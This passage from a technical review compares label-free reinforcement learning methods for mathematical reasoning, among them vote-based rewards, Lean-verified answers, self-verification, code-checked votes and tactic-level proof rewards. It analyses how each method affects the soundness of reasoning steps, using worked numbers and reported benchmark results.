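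One control experiment gives reason to doubt the lead over voting. It rewarded the voted answer if Lean proved it and fell back on the majority vote if Lean did not, so the reward was identical to plain voting. Yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2, compared with 41.4 under plain voting, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 28.3, compared with 32.6. The paper attributes these drops to rewarding an unverified majority, but plain voting does that too. Vote training may vary a lot from run to run, depending on whether the model has collapsed by the last checkpoint. Gaps of 4 and 7 points between runs with the same reward make a lead of 1 to 3 points hard to interpret.

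The proofs also slow training. At the start, they added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, though the added time fell as the system reused stored results.

### What a proved answer does for soundness

The best argument that checking the voted answer improves the steps is indirect. Voting selects against sound reasoning chains mainly when the voted answer is wrong. If a check removes those wrong answers, the remaining voted answers work like an answer key.

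The figures for JURY-RL show how far this goes in practice. Of the answers that the Lean pipeline accepted, 84.5% matched the answer key. Lean's logic is not to blame for the rest, because it can correctly prove a statement that mistranslates the question. The pipeline also accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. At the start of the Qwen2.5-7B run, the voted answer was right on 50.9% of questions and the pipeline accepted 53.0% of voted answers. Together, these figures give the following counts per 100 questions:

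| | Lean accepts a proof | No proof |
|---|---|---|
| Voted answer right | 45 | 6 |
| Voted answer wrong | 8 | 41 |

Plain voting would reward the wrong answer on 49 of these questions, while JURY-RL does so on 8, so training with JURY-RL favours unsound chains far less often.

The 6 right answers without a proof create a new problem. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give the correct answer, one gives a wrong answer, and Lean finds no proof. ResZero gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38 and the wrong one +2.65, which are the advantages from a majority vote with the signs reversed. This penalizes sound chains even though the vote was right. If all eight rollouts agree, every reward is zero and nothing changes.

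In the earlier question where a wrong answer led by 45 chains to 40, repeated voting reduced soundness from 30% to zero. If Lean rejected the wrong answer and the remaining 15 chains all gave different answers, ResZero would give chains with the correct answer an advantage of about +0.85. The correct answer would probably soon win the vote, and Lean could then prove it. Soundness would rise towards 75%, the same limit as with an answer key.

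Even with a perfect check on the voted answer, label-free training can at best improve the soundness of the steps as much as training with an answer key, because both also reward unsound chains that reach the correct answer.

### A model that checks its own solutions

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checks whole solutions instead of bare answers. A single model both solves problems and verifies solutions. For each question, it samples 32 rollouts, takes a vote, and reviews up to 8 of the rollouts that gave the voted answer. It is prompted to go through each solution step by step, point out any mistake and finish with a verdict. Training uses the question only if more than half of the verdicts are positive. Every rollout with the voted answer then gets the reward, including any that the verifier rejected.

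The verifier has no answer key either, so its reward also comes from the vote. It is rewarded for approving a solution with the voted answer and for rejecting one with the least common answer. If it correctly objects to a chain that reached the voted answer, 1/4, by striking out the sixes, it gets no reward. The verifier is prompted to check the steps, but its reward trains it to approve unsound chains that reach the popular answer.

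TIPS learned to find wrong steps without being rewarded for it, but it had an answer key. Nobody has tested CoVerRL's verifier on solutions that have correct answers but wrong steps. One example in the CoVerRL paper suggests that the verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The problem asks for the angle between two lines, which is 90°. One line satisfies 6x = −y = −4z, and setting these expressions equal to t gives z = −t/4, but the solution used z = t/4. It then calculated an angle of about 114.8° and answered 120°. The verifier repeated the sign error and rejected the solution only because 120° did not match the calculation.

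On three models, the method made first attempts 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than plain voting did, averaged over four benchmarks. The lead grew to 4.7–5.9 points when the models could check and revise their answers. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of voted answers that were right rose from 75% to 88% during training, compared with about 70% under plain voting.

Filtering out questions explains only part of this. On MATH-500, the same model's first-attempt accuracy was 65.1% with plain voting, 67.1% with CoVerRL but no filter, and 69.0% with the filter. Late in training, the verifier rejected about 5% of the correct solutions and nearly half of the incorrect ones, so more than half of the incorrect solutions still passed.

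Pan and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as a verifier on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. Part of that rise came from better solutions. The trained model's first attempts were right 76.8% of the time, so a verifier that approved everything would have scored about 77%. The improvement required written reasoning. When the researchers turned off the model's extended reasoning, its reviews shrank to a bare verdict within 100 training steps and were much less accurate.

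*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a more selective use of self-checking. When the vote is weak, the model checks several of the leading answers and trains on the best one that passes. If none passes, it skips the question.

### Votes backed by a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* presents T3RL, which checks each rollout's answer by running code. A small coding model turns the rollout into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the answer. In the best setting, a rollout whose answer matches the output gets five votes and any other gets one. If both rollouts that answered 4 in the earlier example matched and none of the others did, 4 would beat 7 by ten votes to three.

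T3RL's test is closer to checking a chain than a Lean proof of the answer is, because the coding model bases its program on the rollout's reasoning. But the test compares only the final results, so a program that divides 16 by 64 would confirm the answer of a chain that got 1/4 by striking out the sixes in 16/64. T3RL also rewards every rollout that gave the winning answer, even those that failed the test.

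On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with T3RL and 15.8% with plain voting. T3RL also scored higher than plain voting in all 15 comparisons across five models and three benchmarks. Most of the AIME gain depended on having a separate coding model write the test programs. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote them itself, it scored 16.7%. For two other models, checking their own work was nearly as effective as using the coding model.

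T3RL's check is weak on individual rollouts. Its verdicts were right 73.2% of the time, but only 39.4% of the rollouts that passed had the correct answer, and it accepted only 51.5% of the correct rollouts. Together, these figures imply that about 21% of all rollouts were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been right more often, about 79% of the time. The check still helps the vote because a rollout that passes is nearly twice as likely to be correct as an average one. Giving extra votes to rollouts that passed worked better than discarding all those that failed.

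The largest gain came from logic puzzles with two characters, each of whom always tells the truth or always lies. A constraint solver checked the solutions. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after vote training and 78.5% with T3RL. Because these puzzles have only four possible answers, a guess can easily pass the check, so the gain is weaker evidence of better reasoning than of better answers.

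### Doubting the vote without outside evidence

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, try to limit the damage from wrong votes without checking anything outside the model. Their method has three parts:

- It treats every answer in turn as if it were correct, calculates the GRPO update for each, and combines the updates with more weight on common answers.
- If even the most common answer has too few votes, it sets all rewards to zero and lowers the advantage of every rollout.
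- It gives each question a fixed weight, which is higher if the original model's answers agreed more often.

The first part reduces the harm from a close vote. On the question with a 45–40 split, plain voting gives chains with the correct answer an advantage of −0.90. If the weights were proportional to the votes, those chains would get +0.07 and chains with the wrong answer would get +0.16. Training would still favor the wrong answer, but it would no longer push the correct one down.

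Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks with RESTRAIN, compared with 42.2% with plain voting and 51.4% with an answer key. The near tie with the answer key depends on the two science benchmarks. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 46.1% with RESTRAIN and 49.0% with the answer key.

RESTRAIN measures doubt by how much the rollouts disagree, so it offers little protection when the model is consistently wrong. If 90% of the rollouts share an invalid method, the question would get a large weight. If a hard question produces a few sound chains among scattered errors, RESTRAIN could penalize every rollout, including the sound ones. Wang and colleagues use a related idea in PC-Dr.DPO, which reduces the influence of votes that could easily change with another sample, but it cannot identify a wrong answer that wins nearly every sample.

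### How surprising another model finds the text

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, drop the vote and have a model from another family score the text. Cross-model entropy is the average of

−log (probability that the second model gives the next token)

over a response. Lower values earn higher rewards. In their experiments, the researchers scored each token separately and compared it with tokens at the same position in the other responses.

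This reward covers every word of a chain, unlike a proof of the answer. If only the model in training makes the mistake of cancelling digits, the second model may assign that step a low probability and therefore a low score. If both models make the same mistake, the step will score well. A correct but unusual step can also score lower than routine text at the same position in another response.

It is unknown whether the method favours sound steps in practice, because Gorbett and Shirazi tested it only on open-ended requests, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Two language-model judges preferred the trained models' responses to those of the untrained versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Some of the gain may not have come from the second model's knowledge, since Qwen2.5-0.5B achieved a win rate of 55.8% even when trained with scores from a second model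 with random parameters. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct.

### When the proof is the output

If the model's output is a formal proof, checking the answer and checking the chain are the same thing. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained models to write proofs in Lean, where each step is a command called a tactic. Every tactic in a completed proof gets full credit. In a failed proof, Lean identifies the first tactic with an error, and that tactic and all later ones get the score for errors. The tactics before it get a separate score because Lean has verified them.

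The β in Wen and colleagues' theorem is zero here because an unsound chain can never earn the reward for a complete proof. The limit for soundness is then 100% instead of 67% or 75%, as long as the formal statement matches the theorem being proved. Lean's approval of a single tactic shows only that the tactic is valid, not that it contributes to the proof.

Training the model STP-Lean with scores for tactics raised the share of MiniF2F problems it solved within 64 attempts from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, the share barely changed (19.1% before and 19.0% after). Kim and Yun report that training with tactic scores worked better than rewarding only complete proofs in most of their settings.

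Most chains are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having a language model write each step of a proof twice, once in prose and once in Lean. Lean checks the formal step, and the result becomes the label for the prose step. The resulting dataset has 152,005 labelled steps from 10,634 proofs, with no human labels.

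Lean's approvals were much more reliable than its rejections. In a blind check, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs that the method had labelled correct. But many rejected steps were sound in prose and failed only because of how the model had written them in Lean. The researchers removed the failure types where this was most common, but even in the two largest categories they kept, Claude judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound. A reward based directly on these labels would therefore penalise many valid steps.

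The labels still worked well for training a PRM. After training on them, Qwen3-4B labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same training on PRM800K's human labels raised this to 60.3%, although the human labels gave better results on ProcessBench.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained the same model on 19,200 mathematics problems for 500 updates, rewarding it only for matching the final answer in the answer key. Its score for labelling steps in the test proofs barely changed, at 48.3%, and its F1 on ProcessBench fell from 74.3 to 71.2. The training therefore did not make the model better at recognising sound steps, but its own chains could still have improved, because writing steps is a different task from judging them.
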